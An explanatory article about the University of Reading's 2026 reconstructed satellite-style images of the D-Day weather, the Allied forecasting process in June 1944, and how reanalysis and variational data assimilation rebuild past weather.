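# The reconstructed satellite-style images of the D-Day weather

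## What did the forecasters release in August 2026?

On 27 August 2026 the University of Reading, in southern England, released six pictures of the clouds over Britain, the English Channel and northern France on 6 June 1944. That was D-Day, when about 160,000 Allied troops crossed the Channel to land in German-occupied Normandy. No weather satellites existed in 1944, so scientists computed the satellite-style pictures from weather readings that observers took at the time. The pictures are estimates of how the sky might have looked from space.

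Ed Hawkins, a climate scientist at the University of Reading, made the pictures with forecasters at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation that runs one of the world's main global forecasting systems. The university described the work in a short press release, *D-Day satellite image shows the storm brave troops dodged* (2026). Neither Hawkins nor ECMWF seems to have published a fuller technical account since.

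General Dwight Eisenhower, the Allied supreme commander, had planned the D-Day landings for 5 June, but James Stagg, his chief weather adviser, persuaded him to wait for better weather. The troops landed a day later, in conditions that were better but not good. According to LEX 18 (2019), a Kentucky television station, high winds and rough seas could capsize vessels, rain could bog down the men on the beaches, and thick cloud or fog could hinder the supporting aircraft.

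Stagg's advice is also the subject of *Pressure*, a film with Andrew Scott as Stagg and Brendan Fraser as Eisenhower. The university timed its release to the film, which had opened in the United States in May and was due in British cinemas on 9 September. The link to the film probably explains why the announcement emphasizes drama and gives little detail about the method.

On 6 June 1944, people saw the clouds only one patch at a time, from the ground, a ship or a cockpit. The first American weather satellite, TIROS-1, was launched in 1960, according to Penn State's *When Weather Made History*, and its first pictures arrived on 1 April, almost sixteen years after D-Day.

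### Photographs and reconstructions

The university worded the body of its release carefully enough, describing an image that "looks like a satellite photo" and offering the files for download as "satellite reconstructions". But it used the phrase "D-Day satellite image" without qualification in the headline, and the opening sentence mentioned "newly built satellite images", which a hurried reader could take for restored old photographs.

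Some news outlets made clear that the images were reconstructions, while others dropped that qualification in places. Gizmodo put the word "reconstructed" in its headline, *Reconstructed Satellite Images Show How Close D-Day Came to Disaster*, and explained that the researchers had generated what satellite images might have looked like. Popular Science described the method properly but then referred to "the resultant satellite images". IFLScience's *On June 5, 1944, Meteorologists Made One Of The Most Important Weather* (2026) ended its headline with "New Satellite Images Reveal How Tough Conditions Were", and the word "reconstruction" first appeared in the picture caption.

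Forecasters use the phrase "satellite image" loosely among themselves, usually without harm. In *Simulated satellite image for a period of 100-days*, ECMWF called a video "a satellite image of the future". The video covers 1 May to 8 August 2032, and ECMWF computed it from a climate projection. The future date makes it clear that the video isn't real footage. Readers could mistake a picture of 1944 for a photograph, especially if they don't know when satellites began, so "satellite-style image" is the safer name.

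The D-Day pictures start from measurements, unlike some AI-generated weather images. A European Geosciences Union blog post, *AI-generated Images* (2025), sets a real infrared picture of Hurricane Katrina beside an AI-generated one of a tropical cyclone over France. The two look alike, but the second has no atmospheric data behind it, and both the structure and the location of its storm are physically implausible.

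AI appears nowhere in the August release. Some confusion is likely because University of Reading's *AI D-Day weather forecast falters under pressure* (2026), an announcement tied to the same film, came out a week later. It was about a separate study, co-authored by Hawkins, of how well an AI model would have forecast the storm.

### The method, as the university gave it

A reanalysis is a complete record of past weather that scientists make by feeding old observations into a modern weather model. The university wrote that the team fed old weather readings into a reanalysis, which "fills in the gaps between real measurements" and so recreates the whole sky.

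That wording is slightly off, because the weather model takes in readings and produces the reanalysis. The release therefore leaves it unclear whether Hawkins and the forecasters ran a new reconstruction for June 1944 or drew the clouds from an existing reanalysis. Using an existing one is far less work and seems more likely.

Popular Science said that reanalysis allows for biases in past instruments, which is fair as a general description. Gizmodo equated the gap-filling with what the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration calls "gridding", but this understates what reanalysis does. Gridding usually means estimating values on a regular grid from the nearest measurements. A reanalysis uses a weather model to calculate what the air between the measurements was doing, based on the physics of how air moves, cools and forms cloud.

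### What the university left out

The university did not name the reanalysis. ECMWF has at least two reconstructions that cover the date. ECMWF's *D-Day Analyses* presented one on the seventieth anniversary of the landings, as part of a project to build weather records for the whole twentieth century. Another is ERA5, the fifth-generation reanalysis that ECMWF produces for the European Union's Copernicus Climate Change Service. ERA5 covers the whole world hour by hour from January 1940, and Copernicus' *C3S Weather Replay App lets users explore historical weather conditions* gives D-Day as an example of what the public can look up in it.

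ERA5 is the best guess for the reanalysis behind the August pictures, because it is current and hourly, and ECMWF made it. Two reanalyses of the same morning can differ because they use different versions of the weather model and different collections of old readings. Even a modest difference in the position of a front would move the edge of the cloud across a beach.

The university also did not explain how the team turned numbers into a picture. ECMWF's routine forecast charts include *Simulated images*, which estimate the radiation a weather satellite would detect, given the temperatures and cloud layers in the model. The team may well have used the tool that makes these charts for 1944. One of the six pictures shows midnight, when a satellite camera that depends on daylight would have recorded very little, so the team either imitated an infrared instrument, which senses heat and works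 in the dark, or lit the scene artificially.

The six pictures run from midnight to 3 pm, which would fit intervals of exactly three hours. They are arranged clockwise from the top left, so reading them row by row puts the later ones out of order. The university did not state which time zone it used, and for June 1944 that makes the times ambiguous.

Meteorologists use universal time (UTC), here equivalent to Greenwich Mean Time, so that observations from different countries line up. The invasion forces used wartime Double British Summer Time, which was two hours ahead of UTC. The first American troops came ashore at 6.30 am their time, or 4.30 am UTC, and the British and Canadian landings followed about an hour later.

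If the times are in UTC, a 6 am panel would show the sky at 8 am on the soldiers' watches, when men were already ashore on all five beaches. If they are in the soldiers' time, it would show the sky half an hour before the first landing. UTC is more likely, since reanalysis data come in UTC and three-hourly steps from midnight match the standard hours for weather observations. The two-hour difference matters because the sky was changing that morning, and Hawkins himself said the timing of the weather was critical to within a few hours.

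### What Hawkins claimed for the pictures

In the release, Hawkins said the troops set off into a sky "still breaking up after days of storms". He said that a day earlier, "or a few hours either way", the weather could have stopped the invasion and changed the outcome of the war. He also said the images convey what soldiers, sailors and pilots faced "in a way written reports alone cannot", and show "how much was riding on a small break in the cloud".

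The pictures support some of these claims better than others. A series of cloud pictures can show the sky breaking up, but all six are of 6 June, so the comparison with a day earlier needs other evidence. Cloud was also only part of the danger, since wind and waves could swamp a landing craft. A view from above gives no wave height, no direct reading of the surface wind and little idea of how low the cloud hung. No weather record can settle claims about the outcome of the war.

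Cloud did matter in its own right. John Ross, who wrote a book about the D-Day forecast, told History.com in 2014 that the Allies relied on their air forces to protect the landings from German armour, artillery and reserves, and that too much cloud over Normandy would keep them from doing it effectively. Gizmodo quoted his remarks but overstated the role of the cloud. Hawkins had said that the weather *could* have stopped the invasion, but Gizmodo wrote in its subheading that a "surprisingly small break in the clouds" had "made the landings possible", which presents a plausible contribution as the deciding cause.

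Gizmodo's coverage also differed from the university's release on where the cloud broke. The release described cloud over Britain and much of the Channel, with thinner cover over parts of southern England and northern France. Gizmodo's caption described cloud over nearly everything except the Channel and the French beaches, and its article called the thinner patches "cloudless".

The university offered one check on the pictures. It cited the Copernicus Climate Change Service for the first weather report from the Normandy beaches that morning, which gave mainly sunny conditions and a north-westerly wind. Gizmodo reported this as a comparison with Copernicus data, which would be a much broader test than a comparison with one written report. If the pictures came from ERA5, that test would also be circular, because ERA5 is Copernicus data. It is unclear whether the written report matches the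 university's opening sentence, which described thick cloud over France and the Channel that morning.

### Lows, fronts and pressure charts

The forecasters of 1944 had no cloud pictures, so they reasoned from pressure charts, which are maps of air pressure at sea level. Lines called isobars join places with equal pressure, as contour lines join places of equal height. Pressure is measured in hectopascals (hPa), which are equal to the older millibars, and averages about 1013 hPa at sea level. Because the Earth rotates, wind blows roughly along the isobars instead of straight from high pressure to low, and it blows harder where the isobars are closer together.

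A low, or depression, is an area of lower pressure than its surroundings. In the northern hemisphere the wind circles it anticlockwise. Air rises in and around a low and cools, and its moisture forms cloud and rain, which is why a large low often looks like a spiral or a comma from space. A cold front is the leading edge of colder air moving round the low. It usually brings a band of cloud and rain, and behind it the sky often clears to scattered cloud while the wind shifts towards the north-west. A ridge is a long area of higher pressure, often between two lows, that tends to bring a short spell of quieter weather.

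June 1944 had all of these. According to the Met Office, Britain's national weather service, a low and its cold front forced the postponement of D-Day from 5 to 6 June, and a ridge of high pressure allowed the forecasters to expect better weather on the 6th.

The improved weather was still not calm. The Met Office's *Weather Observation Chart at 1300 GMT on 6 June 1944 (D-Day)* shows isobars still close together over the Channel, a sign of breezy weather and rather rough seas, which the Met Office notes were not ideal for flat-bottomed landing craft. The chart's time was three in the afternoon by the troops' watches, more than eight hours after the first landings.

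## How was the D-Day forecast made in 1944?

Landing craft needed fairly calm water, and the aircraft, parachute troops and naval gunners each had their own weather requirements. The planners had to find a date when the weather would suit them all and the tide and moon would also be right. They could look up the tide and moon in advance, but for the weather they depended on six forecasters who often disagreed, and on Stagg, who had to turn their arguments into a single forecast for Eisenhower.

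### What the invasion needed

The planners wanted the first troops to land soon after dawn on a low but rising tide. Low water exposed the German obstacles on the beaches, so crews could steer around them. The rising water then helped each landing craft back off the sand and make room for the next. According to the Arizona Geographic Alliance, landing at half tide also left the infantry less open beach to cross than at dead low water.

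The airborne troops were to go in the night before the seaborne assault and needed moonlight to find their landing zones, which sharply limited the choice of dates. According to the British Chiefs of Staff's 1943 memorandum *The Effect of Weather on Operation "Overlord"*, the tides suited an assault for only two periods of five or six days in each lunar month, one around the full moon and one around the new moon. If bad weather ruled out the full-moon period, the invasion would have to wait 24 days, or 10 days if the commanders gave up the airborne landings.

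The weather limits varied between documents. The table compares the 1943 figures with those for the final plan, as given by the National WWII Museum's *Pressure, The D-Day Weather Forecast Story* and the Arizona Geographic Alliance. Wind "force" refers to the Beaufort scale, on which force 3 is 8 to 12 mph and force 4 is 13 to 18 mph.

| Condition | British Chiefs of Staff, 1943 | Final plan |
|---|---|---|
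| Wind for the landings | Force 3 or less for four days | Force 3 onshore, force 4 offshore |
| Wind for airborne troops | 20 mph at most | Under 15 mph for parachutes |
| Amount of cloud | At night, six-tenths of the sky at most | At most 30% below 8,000 feet |
| Cloud base | 3,000 feet at night; by day 11,500 feet for high-level bombing, or 5,000 feet for fighter cover alone | No separate figure |
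| Visibility | At least 5 miles | More than 3 miles |
| Moon | Within five days of full | Full |

(The museum gives the offshore wind limit as 13 to 18 knots. Those are the figures for force 4 in miles per hour, so it probably mixed up the units.)

By day, overcast was acceptable if the cloud was high enough. Heavy bombers needed the most room below the cloud, and fighters protecting the ships and beaches needed less than half as much. These limits were less firm than they look in a table. Forces News' *D-Day weather files unearthed* described a copy of Stagg's report of 22 June 1944, found in 2026 at a naval training unit in Plymouth. The report listed minimum conditions for launching the invasion, which were "never wholly accepted by all the forces".

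Accounts also differ on which dates qualified. The museum gives 5 to 7 June. Lawrence Hogben, a New Zealander who forecast for the Royal Navy, listed 5, 6, 19 and 20 June in a diary for the *London Review of Books* in 1994. 19 and 20 June had the right tide but no full moon, so the airborne troops would have had to go in the dark or not at all.

Hogben recalled that the forecasters put the odds against suitable weather on any one of his four dates at 13 to one. Charles Bates, an American who forecast waves for the Admiralty in 1944, wrote in *Sea, Swell and Surf Forecasting for D-Day and Beyond* (2010) that Met Office climatologists had found a 1-in-13 chance of a suitable four-day interval in June, which is 12 to one against. In Stagg's report the odds ranged from 13 to one to 24 to one against, presumably depending on how strict his conditions were.

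Figures of this size are plausible. The Chiefs of Staff counted 19 quiet spells of four days or more in ten Junes, or about two each June. If every spell lasted exactly four days, each would have only one usable starting date, and a date fixed in advance would have had roughly one chance in sixteen of meeting the wind requirement. The odds would be better if some spells were longer, but worse once the cloud limits were included.

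### Three teams on the telephone

The forecasters worked in pairs at three centres. C.K.M. Douglas and the Norwegian Sverre Petterssen were at the Met Office's forecasting centre in Dunstable, north of London. Hogben and Geoffrey Wolfe were at the Admiralty, the Royal Navy's headquarters in central London. Irving Krick and Ben Holzman of the US Army Air Forces were at Bushy Park, south-west of the city, in an office codenamed Widewing. Stagg and his American deputy, Donald Yates, moved at the end of May to Eisenhower's field headquarters at Southwick House, near Portsmouth.

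Scrambled telephone lines connected them all. The rules that the participants agreed on 25 April, which Bates reproduced, required them to settle first where the main pressure systems and fronts were, then how fast these were moving, and then how severe the weather along the fronts would be. Stagg chaired the conferences and was responsible for the final decision on the forecast, but Hogben described him as a "non-forecaster" who presented what the others had agreed.

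The commanders originally wanted forecasts five days ahead, because they needed advice three days before the landings and needed several days of quiet weather after them. The teams practised through May. Hogben judged that month's five-day forecasts "terrible", even though the weather was settled, but counted 18 two-day forecasts that were substantially correct. So in practice Eisenhower would have to base his decision on a forecast for about a day and a half to two days ahead.

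Krick used the analogue method. He searched an archive of old weather charts for one that resembled the current chart, then assumed that the weather would develop as it had before. He claimed useful accuracy up to five days ahead. The method is appealing because it needs no theory of why storms move, but two charts that look alike can differ in small ways that grow over several days, and a surface pressure chart leaves out the upper winds that steer storms. According to the Met Office's *How our weather advice influenced D-Day and Operation Overlord*, the technique worked well in continental climates but was much harder to apply to British weather.

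Petterssen came from the Bergen school, the Norwegian group that had worked out how lows and fronts typically grow and decay. At Dunstable he also used upper-air observations, which aircraft made at several heights on routes between Gibraltar and Norway. He looked for links between the strong winds aloft, later known as the jet stream, and the lows beneath them. A weak low could deepen into a storm if the upper winds were favourable. Douglas relied more on his memory of past British weather and distrusted any forecast beyond a day or two.

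It is unclear how much the upper-air charts helped. ECMWF quoted two men who had worked for the Met Office's forecasters in 1944 and were writing forty years later. Karl Johannessen said the forecasters learned "very, very little" from the charts about what would happen near the surface. Robert Ratcliffe remembered that the upper-air section had persuaded the surface forecaster that the low approaching Britain would deepen and probably stall near the north of the country. If Ratcliffe was right, the charts contributed directly to the warning about 5 June.

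### From "no" to "yes" in two days

On 1 June the Widewing team predicted that a ridge of high pressure would build northwards from the Azores. It expected the weather to worsen on the 3rd and 4th and then improve, so it advised going ahead on the 5th. But Douglas and Petterssen expected a large area of low pressure to bring strong winds and low cloud to the beaches that day.

The forecasters still disagreed on the evening of 3 June. Dunstable and the Admiralty were against landing on the 5th, and Widewing was for it. Stagg sided with the majority. At 9.30 pm by Allied clocks, according to the museum, he told Eisenhower to expect complete cloud cover, at times as low as 500 feet, with winds of 13 to 30 mph and stronger gusts. ECMWF's account adds that Stagg expected no improvement until a cold front had passed through on 7 June, which would have ruled out a landing on the 6th as well.

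Eisenhower provisionally postponed the landings and asked for another briefing before dawn. During the night, new observations showed a stormy front heading for the Channel. The museum credits an earlier report from Blacksod, on the west coast of Ireland, with shaping the forecast. Maureen Flavin, a post office worker there, had recorded falling pressure and rising wind in the early hours of 3 June.

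By the telephone conference at 3 am on 4 June, all three teams opposed landing on the 5th. Hogben thought the new observations had forced the Americans to give way. But Bates, drawing on Yates's later recollections, wrote that Yates had privately ordered Krick to join the majority. Both accounts could be true, but if Yates did give that order, the agreement Eisenhower heard about was less solid than it sounded. At about 4.15 am, while the sky over southern England was still fine, Eisenhower confirmed a 24-hour delay.

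By then Stagg expected the front to pass 24 to 36 hours earlier than he had previously forecast, and the outlook improved further during the day. HMS Hoste, a frigate stationed about 600 nautical miles west of northern Ireland, reported steadily rising pressure. At noon, stations on Ireland's west coast reported a cold front moving east at 30 knots, fast enough to clear Normandy early on the 5th.

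Petterssen also saw a change higher in the atmosphere. *Sverre Petterssen, the Bergen School, and the Forecasts for D-Day* (Fleming, 2004) quotes his description of "a sudden and major reorganization of the atmosphere" over the Atlantic. Until then the upper winds had blown almost straight from west to east, carrying one low after another quickly towards Britain. Now they were bending into large north–south waves. Petterssen concluded that the next Atlantic low would move east more slowly than he had predicted, leaving a gap before its bad weather arrived.

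That evening Widewing and the Admiralty voted to go on the 6th, but Dunstable hesitated. Hogben remembered Petterssen objecting that this was "not the invasion weather we envisaged". But according to Fleming, Petterssen wrote in his memoir that the three teams were in unusual agreement by the end of the day, so he may have been objecting more to the weather than to the forecast.

At 9.30 pm Stagg told Eisenhower that the wind should fall to between 8 and 18 mph along the French coast, with cloud over about half the sky at 2,500 to 3,000 feet. This was much better than the forecast for the 5th but still outside the limits, because the wind could exceed force 3 and there was too much cloud below 8,000 feet. Eisenhower was deciding how far he could relax the requirements, with no promise of good weather for the days afterwards.

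Eisenhower gave a provisional order to go. At 4.15 am on 5 June, with heavy rain falling at Southwick House, Stagg repeated much the same forecast. Admiral Bertram Ramsay and General Bernard Montgomery, who commanded the naval and land forces, were ready. Air Chief Marshal Trafford Leigh-Mallory, who commanded the air forces, thought conditions were borderline or worse in some ways. Eisenhower confirmed the order.

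Hogben credited the awkward committee for the result. He argued that the Americans alone might have sent the fleet into the storm on the 5th, and that the Met Office alone might have refused the 6th too, which would have pushed the invasion to the 19th, when a gale struck the coast. His argument has some merit, though he was not neutral, since his own team had been on the winning side both times. The same committee also unanimously forecast calm weather for the 19th, so discussion did not protect against a mistake that all the forecasters made.

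The film *Pressure* leaves out most of this arrangement. Scientific American's *How the success of D-Day hinged on a weather forecast* pointed out that the film puts all the main characters in one place. The weather historian Sean Potter, quoted in the Arizona Daily Star, said the film brings Stagg into the work only days before the landings, although he had been involved for months. Potter also said it probably exaggerates Stagg's conflict with Krick.

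### Was the forecast right for the wrong reason?

The forecast for 6 June depended on what three weather systems would do. The forecasters expected the low that had forced the postponement to move away north-east, towards Norway. They thought the next low, out in the Atlantic, would slow down or turn towards Greenland. A ridge of high pressure between the two lows would bring a quieter spell over the Channel.

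The forecast was partly right. The cold front cleared the Channel on the 5th, and the Atlantic low did not arrive in time to spoil the landings. But the first low weakened and moved south over the North Sea instead of leaving.

In his 2020 article *Right for the Wrong Reason?*, the Swedish meteorologist Anders Persson drew on transcripts of the forecasters' telephone discussions. He concluded that the forecasters had not predicted particularly well how the weather would develop, and that any lull on the 6th had causes they had not foreseen. According to the American Meteorological Society's summary of the article, the expected ridge did not appear. The lingering low raised the cloud base but did little to slow the wind, which stayed at force 4 to 5.

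Cliff Mass, an American meteorologist, has taken up Persson's argument twice. In *Remembering The Critical D-Day Forecast* (2021), he compared wartime maps and judged that Stagg's team had made the right forecast for the wrong reason. In *The Real Story of the D-Day Weather Forecast* (2026), he added an hourly animation from ERA5 showing the low weakening north-east of England and moving south.

ECMWF had reached a similar finding in 2014, noting that none of the forecasts Stagg discussed in his book had indicated the southward movement. The book is limited evidence because Stagg described the forecasts in words and did not reproduce the charts. Persson's transcripts are better evidence of what the forecasters thought at the time, and they support the same finding.

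The low's exact track is a little less certain. *The D-Day landing of June 1944* (Welker, Bieli and colleagues, 2014) used a different reconstruction, the Twentieth Century Reanalysis, and described the low as weakening and still moving slowly east on the morning of the 6th. ECMWF dated much of the southward movement to between the 6th and the 7th, so the low may have made most of its turn after the first troops landed. Either way, it was closer to the Channel than the forecasters had expected.

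Stagg accepted that he had missed the movement. He wrote later that it made the first landings harder, because it brought fairly strong north-westerly winds on the 6th. It also helped the troops who followed. Stagg had expected westerly or south-westerly winds, strong at times, on the 7th and 8th, but conditions were better than that.

"Right for the wrong reason" therefore seems fair but a bit too harsh. The forecasters were right about the front and the gap the Atlantic low would leave, but they were wrong about the low that most affected the wind on the day, which made their forecast too optimistic. If that low had moved south without weakening, the fleet could have sailed into much worse seas on the same forecast. It is hard to blame the teams for missing the turn, because, as ECMWF points out, meteorologists worked out the relevant upper-air processes only after the war.

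In 2026, Mass gave Krick some credit, saying he had been right that a change in the weather pattern would push the low south. Persson thought the analogue method had performed worse than its supporters claimed but better than its critics alleged. According to the American Meteorological Society, the method picked up the change from west–east winds to a north–south pattern but produced an overoptimistic forecast. Petterssen had noticed the same change on 4 June by looking at the upper air.

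Krick's team had also wanted to land on the 5th. Fleming writes that as late as 1984, Krick still maintained that an invasion that day could have succeeded. But observers had measured winds of force 6 to 7 in the Channel, and force 4 was enough to swamp landing craft. Krick was right about the pattern, but if Eisenhower had followed his advice on the date, the troops would have faced those winds.

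Persson noted that Air Chief Marshal Arthur Tedder, Eisenhower's deputy, asked how confident the forecasters were. A modern forecaster would usually answer with a probability. The disagreements among Stagg's three teams gave some idea of the uncertainty, but his job was to bring the commanders one agreed forecast.

### How much did the Germans know?

Eisenhower later attributed the success of the invasion to having "better meteorologists than the Germans". The Met Office and the German Weather Service gave more credit to better data. Allied codebreakers had broken the Enigma cipher, so the forecasters could add German weather reports to their own. German charts had virtually no observations from Britain and the surrounding waters, which Catherine Ross, the Met Office's archivist, took as a sign that the Germans had failed to break the Allied codes. Jörg Rapp, who runs the German Weather Service's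 library, noted that the Germans had reports from reconnaissance flights, submarines and decoded Russian messages, but he agreed that the Allies had a "decisive advantage".

Persson studied archived German weather maps and found instead that the German forecasters were fairly well informed about the large-scale weather over most of the North Atlantic, "probably thanks to decoded American analyses". Mass accepts this. The American Meteorological Society goes further in its summary, calling the German maps and forecast for 6 June more realistic than the Allied ones.

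The two sides contradict each other more about the codes than about the maps. An American analysis already described where the highs and lows were, so a German forecaster who had one could draw a reasonable map of the Atlantic without readings from British weather stations. Blank areas on a chart are also weak evidence that a forecaster lacked information. ECMWF found no German observations on a British chart for the morning of 6 June, even though the Met Office had access to decoded German data for much of the time.

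ECMWF also compared that British chart with a German one from the same morning. Both broadly agreed with ECMWF's reconstruction, and the British chart put the North Sea low closer to the reconstructed position. This supports a modest Allied advantage but doesn't suggest that the Germans knew little about the conditions. One pair of charts can't show how well either side had forecast the weather two days earlier.

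Better maps would not necessarily have put the German commanders on alert. Fleming writes that the German meteorologists knew new storms were coming in from the Atlantic and judged the weather much too bad for an invasion. Mass thinks they saw the marginal conditions and assumed the Allies would want something better. That assumption was reasonable given the Allies' own written limits, but Eisenhower departed from them.

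Hogben reported a further misjudgement by a Major Lettau, whom he described as Field Marshal Erwin Rommel's chief meteorologist. On 4 June Lettau said there would be no invasion in the next fortnight, reasoning that the Allies had let three fine spells go by in May and could not count on more. This was partly a guess about Allied intentions, so knowing more about Atlantic weather would not have corrected it. Rommel went home on leave, and several other senior officers left their posts.

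Scientific American mentions a 2002 interview in which Heinz Lettau, a wartime German Weather Service meteorologist and possibly the same man, said that German forecasters had also seen the break in the weather. If so, either the commanders ignored the forecast or they did not believe the Allies would use so short a gap. A recollection from almost sixty years later is weak evidence, but it fits Persson's account, in which the forecasters had decent maps, better than the idea that they had almost no information.

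The wind also helped hide the invasion more directly. Welker and colleagues note that it grounded German reconnaissance aircraft, so their crews could not spot the fleet.

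## How does a reanalysis rebuild the weather of a past day?

The British and German forecasters who mapped the weather of 6 June 1944 drew their isobars by hand and used their judgement where they had no reports. In a reanalysis, a weather model fills those gaps. Scientists repeatedly correct the model with the old readings, which lets them estimate even the cloud over places where nobody was watching the sky.

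Weather services use the same correcting procedure, data assimilation, to start their daily forecasts. ECMWF has no forecasts from 1944 because it began forecasting on 1 August 1979, according to Bell (2026) in *Reanalysis methods at ECMWF*. Bell, an ECMWF scientist, also noted that a forecaster has to start before all the latest reports have come in, whereas a reanalysis team has no such deadline and can use readings found in an archive decades later.

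### One cycle, step by step

Data assimilation runs in cycles, each usually covering between six hours and a day:

1. The model makes a short forecast from the previous analysis. This forecast is the background, and it gives a value for every quantity at every point on the model's grid.
2. The system collects the observations for the same period.
3. It works out what each instrument would have shown if the background were exactly right, and subtracts that from what the observer wrote down.
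4. It changes the background to shrink those differences. The size of each change depends on the expected errors of the forecast and of the reading. The result is the analysis.
5. The model makes a new forecast from the analysis, which serves as the background for the next cycle.

Because of the last step, a reading can affect analyses long after it was taken. A ship's pressure report from the mid-Atlantic on 4 June changes the analysis around the ship, then the forecast made from that analysis, and so the background for Normandy two days later. Errors carry forward in the same way. Where there are no observations, the analysis is the same as the forecast, including any errors in it.

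### How much should one reading count?

Suppose the background puts the pressure at a ship's position at 1002 hPa, with a typical error of 2 hPa. The ship's barometer reads 998 hPa, with a typical error of 1 hPa. (These numbers are invented.) The best compromise gives the observation a weight of

$$w = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_o^2} = \frac{2^2}{2^2 + 1^2} = 0.8$$

where $\sigma_b$ is the typical error of the background and $\sigma_o$ that of the observation. The analysis moves 0.8 of the way from the forecast to the reading:

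$$1002 + 0.8 \times (998 - 1002) = 998.8 \text{ hPa}$$

If the barometer is poor, with a typical error of 4 hPa, the weight falls to 4/(4 + 16) = 0.2 and the analysis is 1001.2 hPa. The observer recorded the same pressure in both cases, but the analyses differ by 2.4 hPa.

If the two errors are independent, the analysis should be more accurate than either source alone. Its typical error is about 0.9 hPa with the good barometer and 1.8 hPa with the poor one, so even a poor reading helps a little, provided the system allows for its larger error. If the team assumed an error of 1 hPa for a barometer that was out by 4 hPa, the analysis would give 998.8 hPa and greatly understate its own error. This is a danger with wartime records, since warships in a single anchorage on 6 June reported pressures almost 20 hPa apart.

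### The general formula

A real analysis has to settle millions of values at once, using thousands of readings of different kinds. ECMWF does this with variational assimilation, which searches for the atmosphere with the lowest "cost". Leaving out a correction for faulty instruments, the cost function in Bell's lecture is

$$J(\mathbf{x}) = (\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}_b)^{T}\,\mathbf{B}^{-1}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}_b) + (\mathbf{y}-h(\mathbf{x}))^{T}\,\mathbf{R}^{-1}(\mathbf{y}-h(\mathbf{x}))$$

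- $J$ is the cost, a single number that measures how badly a candidate atmosphere fits the forecast and the observations together.
- $\mathbf{x}$ is the candidate atmosphere, a very long list of pressures, temperatures, winds and humidities at the grid points.
- $\mathbf{x}_b$ is the background, in the same form.
- $\mathbf{y}$ is the list of observations.
- $h(\mathbf{x})$ is what the instruments would have read if the candidate were true. For a ship between four grid points, $h$ estimates the value at the ship's position.
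- $\mathbf{B}$ is a table of the expected errors in the background. It also records how an error in one place or quantity tends to go with an error in another.
- $\mathbf{R}$ is the equivalent table for the observations.
- The raised $-1$ stands for the inverse of a table, which works like division. The raised $T$ turns a column of numbers into a row, so that each term comes out as a single number.

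The first term grows as the candidate departs from the forecast, and the second grows as it departs from the observations. The analysis is the candidate for which the sum is smallest. (Many textbooks put a half in front of each term, which doesn't move the minimum.)

With only one value to find, the formula gives the same answer as the weights. For the ship with the good barometer it becomes

$$J(x) = \frac{(x-1002)^2}{2^2} + \frac{(998-x)^2}{1^2}$$

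Keeping the forecast value of 1002 costs 16, and accepting the barometer's 998 costs 4. The lowest possible cost is 3.2, at 998.8 hPa.

Correcting for faulty instruments adds a few more unknowns. If a barometer always reads 2 hPa low, its readings will differ from the background in the same direction day after day, and the system can estimate that fault along with the weather. But when the model itself has a steady error and there are few reliable readings to reveal it, the system may wrongly attribute that error to the instruments.

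### Fitting a moving storm

Early forms of variational assimilation treated all the readings in a cycle as if they were simultaneous. This is a serious flaw for a fast storm. The cold front that crossed Ireland on 4 June was moving at 30 knots, so it travelled about 170 km in three hours, roughly the distance from Portsmouth to the beaches.

*Fifty years of data assimilation at ECMWF* (2025) describes the remedy ECMWF introduced in 1997, four-dimensional variational assimilation (4D-Var). The fourth dimension is time. The system looks for a starting state from which the model's forecast over the whole period comes as close as possible to each reading at the time it was taken. In the formula, $h$ now includes a forecast up to the time of each observation.

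The computer runs the full model once from the background and records the misfits. It then uses a simplified, coarser version of the model to find a correction that reduces them, and runs the full model again from the corrected state. A few rounds of this are usually enough, whereas trying every possible starting state would take far too long.

The method also keeps the weather physically consistent. Because the whole sequence has to come from one run of the model, the system can't lower the pressure at one point without changing the wind around it.

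### From a pressure reading to wind and cloud

Forecast errors usually extend over a wide area. If a low is 200 km too far west in the background, the pressures will be wrong across the whole region. So if the ship's barometer shows that the forecast pressure was too high, it was probably too high nearby as well. $\mathbf{B}$ contains an estimate of how strongly the errors at different places are correlated.

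A second point, 300 km from the ship, has no observation. If the background error there is also 2 hPa and has a correlation of 0.5 with the error at the ship, the good barometer's reading lowers the analysed pressure there by 1.6 hPa, half the 3.2 hPa correction at the ship.

The pressure difference between the two places has now changed by 1.6 hPa, and wind depends on differences in pressure. At the latitude of the Channel, a change of that size over 300 km alters the wind by about 4 metres per second, or 9 mph, ignoring surface friction. A single barometer reading has therefore changed the estimated wind by one or two steps on the Beaufort scale, without any wind measurements.

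The corrections affect cloud last, by changing where the winds carry air and where it rises. The model forms cloud where rising air cools enough for its moisture to condense, and clears the sky where air sinks. A pressure reading west of Ireland can therefore change the speed of the model's cold front and shift the back edge of a cloud band over Normandy many hours later.

Each step adds some uncertainty. A reanalysis can have the right pressure but the wrong cloud if the air in the model is slightly too dry, and barometer readings give very little information about moisture. ECMWF acknowledged in 2014 that cloud is hard to get right in some kinds of weather even today, and harder with the observations that survive from 1944.

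ERA5 uses about 17,000 observations a day for 1940 and 26 million a day for 2021, by Bell's figures. When observations are plentiful, each one makes a small, local correction. Because observations from the 1940s are sparse, each has to correct a much wider area, and the detail between them depends more on the model.

### Where do the expected errors come from?

The background error of 2 hPa in the worked example was an assumption. A real system has to estimate this error without knowing the true state of the atmosphere in 1944. ECMWF does this by running an ensemble, a set of reconstructions with small random changes to the inputs. The reconstructions differ more where the observations and the model's physics constrain the weather less, so the system uses a larger background error there and gives the readings more weight.

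Bell explains that ERA5 estimates the errors in its background forecast by combining the spread of its ten ensemble members, which changes with the weather, with a fixed estimate of typical errors. For all years before 1979, the fixed estimate is based on the observing network of 1958, which was considerably better than the one in 1944 because countries had expanded it for the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58. ERA5 may therefore give its background forecast slightly too much weight for D-Day, though the spread should partly compensate.

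The spread also doesn't measure errors that all ten members share. They use nearly the same model, so if it tends to clear the sky too quickly behind a cold front, they will probably all do so, and the spread will be small despite the error.

### The quick attempt of 2004

ECMWF first reconstructed the weather of June 1944 for the sixtieth anniversary of the landings. The reconstruction was also a kind of retirement present for ECMWF's departing director, David Burridge, who was born in June 1944. The team used a slightly updated version of the system behind ERA-40, a recently finished ECMWF reanalysis that went back only to 1957, thirteen years after the landings.

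The team took shortcuts, such as using observations from a single collection. It used sea-surface temperatures from a different year because it had no 1944 temperatures ready to use. It also didn't adjust the system for readings that were fewer and worse than those from 1957 onwards.

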